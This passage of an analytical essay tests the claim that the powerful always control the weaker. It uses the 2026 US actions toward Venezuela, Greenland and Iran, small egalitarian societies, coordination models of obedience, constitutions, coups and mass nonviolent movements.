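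Portugal used its base in the Azores, Atlantic islands where American military aircraft refuelled, as leverage against the United States. In 1961 the Kennedy administration voted against Portugal at the United Nations over its rule in Angola. The agreement on the base was due to expire at the end of 1962, and the Portuguese dictator, António Salazar, made clear that he might not renew it. Washington softened its criticism. Salazar then let the Americans stay on without a new long-term agreement, so they remained at risk of losing the base.

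An ally can even gain leverage from being close to collapse, if its fall would seriously harm its patron. American officials spent years urging South Vietnam's leaders to reform, with limited success, because the leaders knew that the United States would not abandon them for failing to do so. In October 1972 the South Vietnamese president, Nguyen Van Thieu, refused to accept a peace agreement that the Americans had negotiated with the North, delaying it for three months.

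By January 1973, however, President Nixon wanted to leave Vietnam more than he wanted Thieu's approval. He told Thieu that the United States would sign the peace agreement with or without him, and Thieu gave way. Two years later Thieu's government fell, and the United States did not send its forces back to save it.

Portugal used its leverage to quiet American criticism, but couldn't use it to keep its African colonies. Iceland likewise won control over fishing in its own waters, but no general say over what Britain or the United States did. In 2006 the United States withdrew its forces from Keflavík, although Iceland's government wanted them to stay. The Cold War was over and Washington no longer thought it needed the base, so Iceland could have gained very little by threatening to close it.

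## What happened when the United States relied on superior force in 2026?

In 2026 the United States used force against Venezuela and Iran and threatened to use it against Greenland, with very different results. By early December, Venezuela was selling its oil on American terms. Greenland had agreed to more American bases but was still Danish, and Iran was still obstructing one of the world's main oil routes after nine months of war.

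The United States was far stronger than the other side each time, so differences in strength don't explain the results. The American defence budget was about $1 trillion, roughly nine times the output of Venezuela's economy in 2025. Iran spent less than a fiftieth as much as the United States on its armed forces. Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, has 57,000 people and no army. The cases differed more in what Washington wanted and what the other side could do about it.

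### Venezuela

For years the United States had wanted Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's authoritarian president, out of office. In 2019 the first Trump administration put sanctions on the state oil company to make him give up power, but he stayed. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized him and his wife and took them to the United States to face narco-terrorism and other charges.

The rest of Maduro's government remained. Delcy Rodríguez, his vice-president and oil minister, became acting president with Trump's backing. Trump passed over Edmundo González, whom the State Department had called the rightful winner of the 2024 election, and María Corina Machado, the best-known opposition leader. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026), Trump reportedly warned Rodríguez that she would face consequences worse than Maduro's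 if she didn't cooperate.

Rodríguez did cooperate. Trading companies now sell Venezuelan oil and pay the proceeds into accounts controlled by Washington, which passes money on to Caracas. In July Trump put the total collected at more than $13 billion. Rodríguez's government has also loosened its ties with Cuba and Iran, opened the oil industry to private companies and extradited one of Maduro's key allies.

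On 28 August Trump announced a much larger oil deal. It gives a company owned by a Venezuelan businessman the rights to 17 oil fields, which hold about a fifth of the country's reserves, according to Newsday's *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal* (2026). The Pentagon gets 35 per cent of the company, and the State Department can buy 20 per cent of the output at cost. Rodríguez had announced a term of 25 years, but the White House said 100, according to Güngör's *US secures 100-year concessions in Venezuela oil deal* (2026).

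A military agreement followed on 18 November. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said in Caracas that Venezuela had gone from an aggressive threat to "a compliant security partner" (PBS News, *Hegseth announces U.S. and Venezuela deal to reestablish military ties*, 2026).

In Dahl's terms, how much power the United States had over Rodríguez depends on what she would have done otherwise. She already had good relations with foreign oil companies, so she may have wanted some of the new investment anyway. But it is hard to believe she would have turned away from Cuba and Iran, or let Washington hold the oil money, without the raid.

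Washington has also given her much in return. In April it lifted its sanctions on her, and it has reportedly told prosecutors not to pursue her. Her brother Jorge presides over the National Assembly, and the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, remains in office despite a US indictment. Her government released more than 800 political prisoners between January and May, but a Venezuelan human rights group counted 382 still in prison in early August.

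There is still no date for an election. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) sets out the order of steps that Washington wants:

1. Venezuela renews its supreme court before the end of 2026.
2. It renews its electoral authority shortly afterwards.
3. Rodríguez declares the presidency vacant.
4. That declaration opens a six-month period for calling an election.

Machado returned from exile on 25 October and wants a vote in 2027. Seelke (2026), in *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, reports that American officials have indicated a date of late 2027 or early 2028. The constitution allows an acting government only 180 days, and Rodríguez passed that limit in July.

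The lack of an election is a failure of American control only if Washington has really been pressing for one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio put democracy last in a three-stage plan, after stability and economic recovery, and the administration has relaxed sanctions without requiring a public timetable for a vote. These choices are some evidence that the administration cares more about oil than about an election.

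It is also unclear how long the arrangement will last. Former American energy officials warn that a later government in either country could challenge the oil deal. Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, nationalised foreign oil companies' property in the 2000s. Days after the raid, the head of ExxonMobil called Venezuela "un-investable".

### Greenland

Trump wanted to own Greenland, and in January he refused to rule out using military or economic force to get it. This caused a crisis inside NATO because Greenland is a territory of Denmark, which is also a member. His adviser Stephen Miller had predicted that no one would fight the United States over the island.

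On 21 January, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Davos, Trump announced the framework of a deal. He ruled out taking Greenland by force and dropped his tariff threats against Europe, as VOV World (2026) reported. He may have changed course because he thought the damage to NATO would be too great, or he may have been bluffing to get a better bargain. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, did not know what was in the framework and insisted that only Greenland and Denmark could make agreements about the island.

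The three governments signed an agreement in New York on 22 September. In the preamble, reproduced in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, they reaffirm Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity and recognise Greenlanders as a people with the right to self-determination. Most of the rest concerns American military access, much of which the United States already had.

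Under a 1951 defence agreement, the United States could already set up bases in Greenland with Denmark's consent, and its forces could move between them. It had only one active base left, Pituffik in the far north. The table compares the main military terms. *Terms of the Greenland Deal* (Hinderaker, 2026) reproduces an analysis by the commentator Arnaud Bertrand that compares some of the old and new wording.

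| | 1951 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New bases | Where both governments agreed, as part of NATO planning | Two named sites, Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, with details still to be agreed; more after consultation |
| Purpose | Defence of the NATO area | Also defence of "the American continent", including a planned missile shield called Golden Dome |
| Movement between bases | The United States "may enjoy" free access, under rules agreed with Denmark | The United States "shall enjoy" free access |
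| Duration | As long as the NATO treaty lasts | No end date; changes only by mutual consent |

The agreement also bars countries outside NATO from keeping forces in Greenland, according to The Korea Times' *What is in the US-Greenland-Denmark security deal?* (2026). Investors from outside NATO, its partner countries and the European Union may not gain control or major influence in sensitive sectors, including mining and critical infrastructure. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations under the agreement.

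Trump described the result as permanent control. Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, said the agreement strengthened common security and recognised the kingdom's sovereignty. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, thought Trump had merely reaffirmed an existing relationship and presented it as a breakthrough. But Bertrand concluded that Trump's account was closer to the truth than Denmark's.

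Much of Bertrand's case rests on Article IV, under which the United States "may establish additional defense areas" and the parties then consult to settle "implementation details based on mutual agreement". Bertrand infers that Denmark has already agreed to any future base in principle. But an American proposal has to cover the base's location, size and activities, so the "details" that require mutual agreement include nearly everything important about the base. If officials can't agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, and the article does not give either side the final decision. Denmark could probably still block a base, though an outright refusal would be harder to justify than before.

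"Permanent" is therefore a fair description, but "control" is not. The United States cannot choose Greenland's government or pass its laws. It also didn't get everything in the January framework. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s NATO Deal Would Mean US Mining and Missiles in Greenland* (2026) cites a European official as saying the framework included mining rights, but the final agreement doesn't address American mining interests. If Denmark had no wish to invite Russian or Chinese troops, the ban on forces from outside NATO was not a large concession, because Denmark, like Dahl's drivers who keep to the right, would have done the same without being told.

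The threats probably won some concessions, because Denmark and Greenland had no obvious reason of their own to bind a future independent state or to give up the old agreement's link to NATO's survival. But Denmark had allowed American bases on the island for decades, and nobody knows how much of the rest Trump could have gotten without threats.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November, with seven members of the pro-independence party Naleraq abstaining. RMF24's *Duński parlament zdecydował w sprawie Grenlandii* notes that Naleraq had until then been the most pro-American party there, but the party argued that this deal was bad for Greenlanders. Denmark's parliament approved the agreement on 19 November by 109 votes to none. It takes effect once Denmark formally notifies Washington.

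Danish lawmakers hoped that this would end the dispute. But in The Standard's *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland* (2026), Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, predicts that the United States will use the treaty to demand more influence over security decisions and resource extraction. Denmark and Greenland signed even though, in Sechser's account, weak states resist moderate demands because they fear that more will follow.

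### Iran

Iran is by far the strongest of the three opponents, and it sits beside the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's petroleum shipments passed through the strait. It is 21 miles wide at its narrowest point, and the shipping lane in each direction is only two miles wide. Iran can stop most of this traffic without defeating the American navy, by making the journey so dangerous that shipowners won't risk it and insurers won't cover it.

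| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| 2 March | Iran closes the strait |
| 13 April | The United States blockades Iran's ports |
| 4 May | The US Navy starts an operation to escort merchant ships, but soon pauses it for talks |
| 17 June | Iran and the United States sign a memorandum in which they agree to a ceasefire |
| 18 June | The United States lifts the blockade and tankers start moving |
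| 25 June | Iran attacks a merchant ship, and the United States goes back to bombing |
| 13 July | Trump reimposes the blockade |
| Late July | Trump halts the air strikes after 13 nights in a row |
| 1 December | Trump says he no longer wants an agreement |

Iran also hit back directly, and on 1 March one of its drones killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Army investigators described the opening barrage on American bases in the region as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026).

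In the June memorandum each side agreed to give up its main means of hurting the other. According to Outlook India's *Iran, Oman Hold Talks to Reopen Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Iran was to reopen the strait, and the United States was to end the blockade within 30 days and let Iran sell its oil. The ceasefire was supposed to last 60 days while they negotiated the remaining issues, but it broke down over who would manage the strait. Oman, on the opposite shore, offered ships a route through its own waters, which angered Tehran. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then attacked ships that had left the routes Iran approved. By 23 July an average of 13 ships a day were crossing, down from 45 during the truce.

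Trump's main demand in later talks concerned Iran's nuclear programme. In September an American official said the United States would discuss nothing else, while Iran wanted to settle the strait and the blockade first. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) describes attempts to agree on a deal in stages, in which Iran would let ships through as the United States ended the blockade. Neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, and after June both had good reason to doubt the other's promises.

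The closure hurt Americans even though their navy was never in danger of losing. By late August petrol cost $4.09 a gallon, up from $3.21 a year earlier, and the government's emergency oil reserve had fallen by more than 100 million barrels since January. Higher prices contributed to the Republicans' severe losses in the November congressional elections. The stronger side's trouble came from its own public, much as Mack predicted in his argument about small wars.

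Pressure also seems to have softened some demands. Ships passed through the strait without paying before the war. At first the United States and the Gulf states flatly rejected Iranian fees, but Ynetnews' *Hormuz talks postponed as Iran, Gulf states struggle* reports that by September their opposition had weakened and Oman was proposing voluntary payments for safety and environmental services. In August, Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) described the Trump administration as ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, but the administration had not done so by December.

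By then Iran's position had worsened. Gulf oil producers exported about 13 million barrels a day in November, roughly 80 per cent of the pre-war level, and about two-thirds of that went through the strait in American-protected convoys. The blockade was also wrecking Iran's economy. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that consumer prices in October were 88.7 per cent higher than a year earlier.

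In Emerson's terms, the United States and its partners were making themselves less dependent on Iran's goodwill. Hegseth's further claim, that the Venezuelan oil deal made the strait "a non-factor for the Western Hemisphere", is hard to accept. If 13 million barrels a day is 80 per cent of normal, the Gulf was still exporting about 3.3 million fewer than before the war, while Venezuela's entire output in July was 1.16 million. Oil also trades on a world market, so a shortage in the Gulf raises prices in Texas too.

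On 1 December Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened that nobody else in the Gulf would export oil if Iran couldn't, and he mentioned docks and pipelines as well as ships. Iran has offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States meets seven conditions, including withdrawing its forces from the region and paying compensation for the war. Trump said he didn't need a deal. Iran had not ended the blockade. The United States had no agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, and ships couldn't use the strait without an escort.

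### What the three cases mean for the claim

Greenland alone refutes the claim that the more powerful always control the weaker. The United States was stronger and wanted the island, but didn't get it. Defenders of the claim could reply that Trump chose not to use force, but "always" includes cases where the stronger party decides that force isn't worth the consequences.

The ceteris paribus version fits these events better, especially in Iran, because defenders of the claim could have named the Strait of Hormuz as an interfering factor in advance. Military planners had worried about the strait for decades, and IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) notes that Iran had long seen control of it as a core deterrent. Greenland needs a different explanation, perhaps the damage from breaking up an alliance. If petrol prices, elections and the need for a cooperative local government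 also count, the list of interfering factors is getting long.

For the statistical version, the score depends on what counts as control:

| What counts as control | Venezuela | Greenland | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting some concession by force or threats | Yes | Probably | Briefly, in June |
| Getting the main thing demanded | Yes on oil; no election yet | No | Not so far |
| Choosing who governs | Partly | No | No |

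A supporter can therefore count three successes and a critic none, without disagreeing about a single event.

The weak version passes easily, since no weak state could have seized Maduro or blockaded Iran.

Even with an agreed scoring rule, three cases are far too few to estimate a tendency. All three involve one powerful state under one president in one year. They may also have affected each other, since the quick success in Caracas could have made a war with Iran look easier than it was. And they have the same selection effect as lists of wars, because all three made the news because of threats or bombing.

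The cases are also unfinished. Venezuelans could elect a government that cancels the oil deal, and Iran could give way next month or outlast Trump. The Taliban looked defeated two months into the American war in Afghanistan, but they retook power in 2021.

On the reading most favourable to the claim, the United States removed a president and took charge of his country's oil revenue without having to occupy it. It frightened an ally into granting military rights with no end date. Iran has delayed the outcome at ruinous expense, but its control of the strait is weakening as more oil gets out under escort, and it will eventually have to accept terms.

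On the least favourable reading, Washington replaced one member of Venezuela's ruling party with another and paid her to cooperate. In Greenland it dropped its real demand in exchange for bases it could probably have negotiated under the old agreement. In Iran it started a war against a much weaker country and lost the free passage through the strait that it had before.

The favourable reading seems to fit Venezuela better, at least until the country holds an election. The unfavourable reading is closer for Greenland, though it gives too little weight to the permanent terms. Iran is harder to judge because both sides are still losing a great deal. But ships were using the strait freely on 27 February, and nine months later the world's strongest navy was escorting them through it.

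## How do the many restrain the powerful few?

Within a country, the people who take orders nearly always outnumber those who give them. A king or president may be richer and better protected than any one subject, but he could not fight all of them at once. Whether the subjects' numbers give them any control over him depends mostly on whether they can act together.

### Socrates' reply to Callicles

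In the *Gorgias*, Plato has Socrates use this fact against Callicles' speech on the natural right of the strong. Socrates first gets Callicles to agree that "superior", "better" and "stronger" all mean the same thing. He then reasons as follows:

1. The many are by nature stronger than the one man on whom they impose their laws.
2. Their laws are therefore the laws of the stronger, and so of the better.
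3. The many believe that equal shares are just, and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
4. Equality is therefore just by nature, and not only by convention.

Callicles complains that Socrates is playing with words. He says he never meant that a pack of slaves, useless except perhaps for their physical strength, could make law by gathering and saying something. By "superior" he means wiser, and he thinks one wise man should rule ten thousand fools.

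Callicles measured superiority by strength until Socrates pointed out that the crowd was stronger. He then defended the rule of the wise instead, but the animals and Persian kings in his speech were examples of force, so they don't support that view.

Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He concluded that nobody is strong enough to be safe alone and that people therefore need a government, not that the weak rule. A lone assassin controls what happens to his victim, but he can't make the victim do anything, and he seldom decides who rules next.

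If a hundred people form an alliance and overpower a strong man, a defender of the claim can reply that the hundred are a single party, which is stronger than he is. On this view the claim still holds, and its critics are wrong to compare the man with each member of the alliance instead of with the whole group.

That reply is partly right, but it creates a difficulty. If a hundred subjects count as one party because of their numbers, they are the stronger party even while they obey, so every obedient population is a counterexample to the claim that the more powerful always control the weaker. If they count as one party only after they have acted together, the claim is true by definition again.

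People's ability to act together can be estimated beforehand from signs such as whether they can meet, talk freely and trust each other. Organisation then counts as a resource, like rifles or money. The claim that the more powerful always control the weaker still holds in this form, but it no longer favours the people who usually quote it, because the stronger party might be the poorest people in the country.

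### Societies that keep their leaders down

In some small societies, ordinary members seem to have routinely restrained their leaders. The American anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why people in many communities of a few dozen to a few hundred live more or less as political equals, when African apes have marked dominance hierarchies and so do kingdoms and states. Other anthropologists had mostly attributed this equality to circumstances. For example, nomads can't own more than they can carry, and a leader whose followers come and go has trouble building up authority.

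Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, objected that no such circumstance is found in every egalitarian society, since some egalitarian peoples farm, keep herds or stay in one place. He surveyed published descriptions of 48 societies, mostly bands and tribes, from several continents. He concluded that followers deliberately restrain their leaders because they dislike being bossed about.

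Their methods range from gossip to killing. People may criticise or mock a leader who acts superior, or ignore what he says. If he persists, they can replace him, move away from him or drive him out. As a last resort they kill him. Boehm cites reports that Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" for making his own deals with outsiders.

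Boehm points out that an entire community can easily kill a powerful man if he has no bodyguards or loyal police. Where clans feud, the killers have to fear revenge unless they belong to the man's own clan. Boehm left out some killings that might have helped his case. The Gebusi of New Guinea killed supposed sorcerers, whom they saw as unusually aggressive, but the anthropologist who had studied the Gebusi did not think they were consciously singling out aggressive men.

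Boehm called the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the rank and file dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. This is close to Socrates' point. A defender of the claim could also cite it, since the group is the stronger party and still controls the weaker.

Later research supports part of this. In *Fiercely Egalitarian* (2025), Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues collected 666 paragraphs from 73 documents about four African peoples: the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, the San of southern Africa, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Okiek, who live mainly in Kenya. They recorded which methods of keeping people equal each paragraph mentioned.

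The Mbuti and the San fit Boehm's account well. The Mbuti ridicule a domineering man with increasing exaggeration until even he is laughing. The !Kung, a San people, use their word for "chief" as a term of mockery. Among the San, older women often start the public criticism, but it generally takes several people working together to stop a man who acts like a big shot.

The Hadza fit Hobbes's alliance less well and are closer to his secret plot. Thomson and colleagues report coalitions against domineering people among the Hadza too, but much of their evidence is about individuals. The Hadza have few ways of making joint decisions. Someone who is tired of a bully can move to another camp, and every man has a bow and poisoned arrows, so a bully has to worry about all of the men.

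The Okiek used fewer of these methods to restrain their leaders. They moved less, and their lineages owned the rights to honey in particular tracts of forest, so they would have had more to lose by leaving. San who settled in one place developed central leaders and differences in wealth. Being able to leave may therefore matter as much as being able to gang up. It also matters for the claim, because a person who walks away from a bully escapes his control without being stronger than he is or dominating anybody.

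Critics doubt that such societies are, or ever were, typical. Thomson and colleagues began with hunter-gatherers worldwide, but the first 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality. They then concentrated on Africa, whose hunter-gatherers are well known for equality. Anthropologists such as Singh and Glowacki argue that today's foragers, many of whom live on land that nobody else wanted, are a poor guide to prehistory. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* mentions archaeological evidence of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast of America. *Whither dominance?* notes that nobody can know for certain how our distant ancestors organised their societies, because behaviour leaves few fossils.

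In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) find that even supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven areas of life, including gender, land and reproduction. They argue that people in these societies resist bosses to protect their own status and freedom, not because they love equality.

Their point about motives does little to weaken Boehm's argument, since he too began with people's dislike of being dominated. Their point about gender is more serious, because Boehm was writing mainly about equality among adult men, and a group of men who allow no chief may still control everyone else. His survey does show that small groups can restrain their strongest members, often without violence, at least where those members have no armed followers.

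Language probably helps the many a good deal. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) simulates a population of entirely selfish individuals who want to dominate others and resent being dominated. As they become better at gossiping, those who resent the leader can join forces against him, and equality appears suddenly. A simulation can show only that this could happen, but sudden change is typical when people will act only if enough others do.

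### Why do the many usually obey?

The subjects of a state can't all talk about a ruler behind his back, as thirty people in a camp can about a bully. Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. Force is always on the side of the governed, he wrote, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true of even the most despotic governments. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

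Hume used "opinion" to mean beliefs about the government, such as that it is useful or has a right to rule. Beliefs about what other subjects of the same ruler will do can matter just as much. A man who hates the king will still pay his taxes if he expects all his neighbours to pay theirs.

An invented example shows why. A ruler has 100 subjects and will fall if at least 60 of them refuse to obey at the same time. Each subject's payoff depends on what he does and on whether the ruler falls:

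| | Ruler falls | Ruler survives |
|---|---|---|
| Subject refuses | +5 | −10 |
| Subject obeys | 0 | 0 |

If everyone else obeys, a subject who refuses gets −10 instead of 0, so nobody has a reason to change. General obedience is therefore stable, even though every subject would be better off if they all refused. If everyone refuses, the ruler falls and each subject gets 5. Anyone who went back to obeying would get 0, so general refusal is stable too.

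If a ruler has 100 subjects, resistance by only some of them is unstable. If 30 refuse to obey, the ruler stays in power, and each of the 30 would do better to give up. If 70 refuse, he falls, and each of the other 30 would do better to join them.

The ruler, his guards and his subjects are the same in both stable outcomes, so an observer who counted soldiers and weapons beforehand could not predict which would occur. This is a deeper problem for the claim than a bad measure of strength, because even a complete list of what each person has would leave out what they expect each other to do.

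If a subject thinks the ruler will fall with probability *p* when he refuses, his average payoff from refusing is 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), so he should refuse if *p* is more than two-thirds. Small changes in what he expects of others can take him past that point. Suppose he thinks each of the other 99 will refuse with a probability of 55 per cent, independently of the rest. The chance that at least 59 of them refuse is then about 21 per cent, and his average payoff from refusing is about −7. At 65 per cent, the chance rises to about 89 per cent and his average payoff to about 3.

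This helps explain why revolutions surprise people, including revolutionaries. In Leipzig, in communist East Germany, about a thousand people joined a demonstration in early September 1989. On 9 October about 70,000 marched, and the security forces held back. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. The government still had as many soldiers as in August, and the number of people who opposed it had probably not grown much.

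It also explains much of what rulers do. If a ruler makes the punishment for a failed revolt severe enough to count as −45, a subject has to be more than 90 per cent sure of success before refusing. Censorship and bans on public meetings can keep people obedient without making the ruler more popular, because they prevent subjects from finding out how many others feel the same way. The French slave code's ban on gatherings had this effect, and also made revolts harder to plan.

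The example is too simple in at least two ways. It rewards only the people who refuse, while in real life those who stay at home usually benefit from the ruler's fall too. Suppose everyone gets 5 if he falls, and each person who refuses loses 1 even when the revolt succeeds. Refusal by all 100 is no longer stable, because any one of them could stay at home without saving the ruler and would get 5 instead of 4. A revolt by exactly 60 is stable, since each of the 60 is needed, but it fails if one of them backs out.

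The subjects in the example are also all alike. In 1978 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter considered what happens if they aren't. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only the first person riots. A newspaper would probably report a revolt in the first case and one man's vandalism in the second, although the two crowds have the same strength and almost exactly the same opinions.

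### Constitutions as a signal to act together

A ruler can also stay safe by mistreating one group of subjects at a time. Suppose the 100 subjects are 50 farmers and 50 merchants, and the ruler takes land from the farmers and gives some of it to the merchants. The 50 farmers can't bring him down by themselves because they have fewer than the 60 people needed, and the merchants have no complaint. Next year he can rob the merchants and pay off the farmers.

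The American political scientist Barry Weingast used a similar model in 1997 to explain how constitutions restrain rulers. Both groups would be safer if each defended the other, but they disagree about what counts as an abuse. The merchants may think, for example, that the farmers' land belonged to the crown. Weingast argued that a constitution can solve this problem by naming in advance the acts that everyone should resist, such as collecting a tax that parliament has not approved. When the ruler commits one of them, each citizen knows that the others also recognize the violation and expect resistance. A ruler who foresees this will stay within the limits, so a constitution that works well may look as if it never needed force behind it.

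Weingast's main historical example is England. In the early 1680s Charles II, with Tory support, moved against the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from the throne. After James became king in 1685, he turned on the Tories too. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, much of James's army deserted, and James fled to France. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred monarchs from several practices, including suspending laws and raising money without Parliament's consent.

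In a more recent case, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the evening of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution says that a president must lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it, so everyone involved knew which vote mattered and where to go. Crowds outside got in the soldiers' way, and the 190 of 300 members who reached the chamber all voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement.

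A written rule is not enough without that expectation. Delcy Rodríguez, for example, has stayed in office past the limit in Venezuela's constitution. Many presidents who want to outstay their term change the constitution first, so that they never obviously violate it. Weingast's theory explains why an agreed limit restrains a ruler better than it explains how people who distrust each other come to agree on one. The merchants also have to turn down the farmers' land today in return for protection they may never need.

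### Why do soldiers obey civilians?

Soldiers are a small minority in most countries, but they have nearly all the heavy weapons. In 1951 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American and allied forces in the Korean War, wanted to extend the war to China. President Harry Truman, a deeply unpopular civilian, dismissed him, and MacArthur flew home. If strength means soldiers and weapons under one's command, MacArthur was far stronger than Truman, but he failed to get Truman to extend the war.

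Truman could give orders to the rest of the armed forces, and MacArthur's own officers would not have followed him against the president. But both were true only because soldiers expected each other to obey the president, an expectation Hume might have called "opinion."

Soldiers who think of rebelling face the same problem as the ruler's 100 subjects. A general can't seize a capital by himself. He needs colonels, who need captains, and each of them wants to be on the winning side because the penalty for a failed coup is often prison or death. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that plotters succeed largely by convincing the rest of the military that they will win, which is why they so often go straight to the television station.

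Officers' expectations of one another can stop a coup. When Spanish officers tried to overthrow the government in February 1981, some commanders waited to see what others would do. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup, and it collapsed. An established habit of obeying civilians has much the same effect as the king's broadcast, because it lets every officer know what to expect of the others. Decent pay and professional pride also help keep soldiers loyal.

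Coups are therefore rare, but about half of all attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, introduced the count that most researchers use. They count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the head of the government, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least a week. They found 457 attempts, about half of them successful. A later version of their data has 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Attempts averaged about one per country every 25 years.

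The success rate of coups depends on which plots are counted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent if they count as failures, and nobody can count the plots that officers considered and dropped. As with wars, people mostly start coups when they think they can win, so a success rate of about half does not mean that an army that would like to govern has an even chance of doing so.

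The rule about holding power for a week also affects which attempts count as successes. Venezuelan officers removed Hugo Chávez in April 2002, but he was back in office within two days, so the attempt counts as a failure. All 13 Venezuelan attempts in the data failed, including one that Chávez led as an army officer in 1992. In Haiti, nine out of 13 succeeded.

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to remove it, a dilemma that another American political scientist, Peter Feaver, described in 1996. Both of Hume's examples illustrate it. Officers of the Praetorian Guard, who were supposed to protect the Roman emperor, killed Caligula in AD 41, and the guard put his uncle Claudius on the throne. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys and trained them as soldiers, known as mamluks, because they expected them to depend completely on their master. In 1250 the mamluks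 murdered the sultan and took over the country, which they ruled for more than 250 years.

Many rulers try to escape the dilemma by dividing their forces. They create a separate presidential guard, put relatives in command or encourage rival services to spy on each other. A plotter then has to win over more people who don't trust him. But units that can't plot together also fight badly together in war, and the guard may turn against the ruler. In July 2023 the commander of Niger's presidential guard detained the president and took his place. Powell and Thyne have since added another coup attempt in Niger, on 29 August 2026, to their data, which they say will be substantially revised.

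### How often do mass movements win?

Citizens without weapons can exploit this dependence on soldiers. In February 1986, the Philippines' defence minister and deputy military chief of staff turned against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos after a fraudulent election. Hundreds of thousands of people filled the road outside the rebels' camps in Manila. They could not have beaten Marcos's tanks, but the tanks stopped because the soldiers inside would not drive over the crowd. More and more units changed sides, and within four days Marcos left the country.

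In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to find out how typical such cases are. They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. By their count, 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the success of nonviolent campaigns mostly to their size. Far more people will join a march than a guerrilla band, because marching takes less training and is less likely to get them killed. A large movement also includes people whom soldiers and officials know, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at unarmed crowds. In the original data, no campaign failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain,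 where a larger share of the population protested in 2011. The monarchy survived with the help of troops from Saudi Arabia, who had less reason than local soldiers to sympathise with the crowd.

Mass movements have become much more common but much less successful. By 2019 the list of campaigns had grown to 628, of which 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods. But according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often than before, but they went from being about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones to about four times as likely.

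Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, with which Chenoweth works, reports the much bleaker finding that governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lab counts only movements for democracy, while the 34 per cent includes nonviolent revolutions with other aims.

More brutal repression does not seem to be the main cause. Peace Science Digest reports Chenoweth's finding that mass killings of nonviolent campaigners have become less frequent in recent years. Governments committed mass killings against 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68 per cent of violent ones. But smaller-scale killing has become more common. Since 2007, 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns have faced some lethal violence, up from 80 per cent before.

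Chenoweth gives more weight to what rulers have learned from earlier movements. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports that rulers now work harder to keep elites loyal, to infiltrate and divide the opposition, and to present themselves as legitimate. In the example of the 100 subjects, these methods raise the number who must refuse, or make each of them less sure that the others will. Movements have also become smaller on average, and more of them include people who fight the police or destroy property, which may scare others off. People can use social media to fill a square in a few days, but a movement that forms this way may have little organisation to fall back on once the government has recovered from the surprise.

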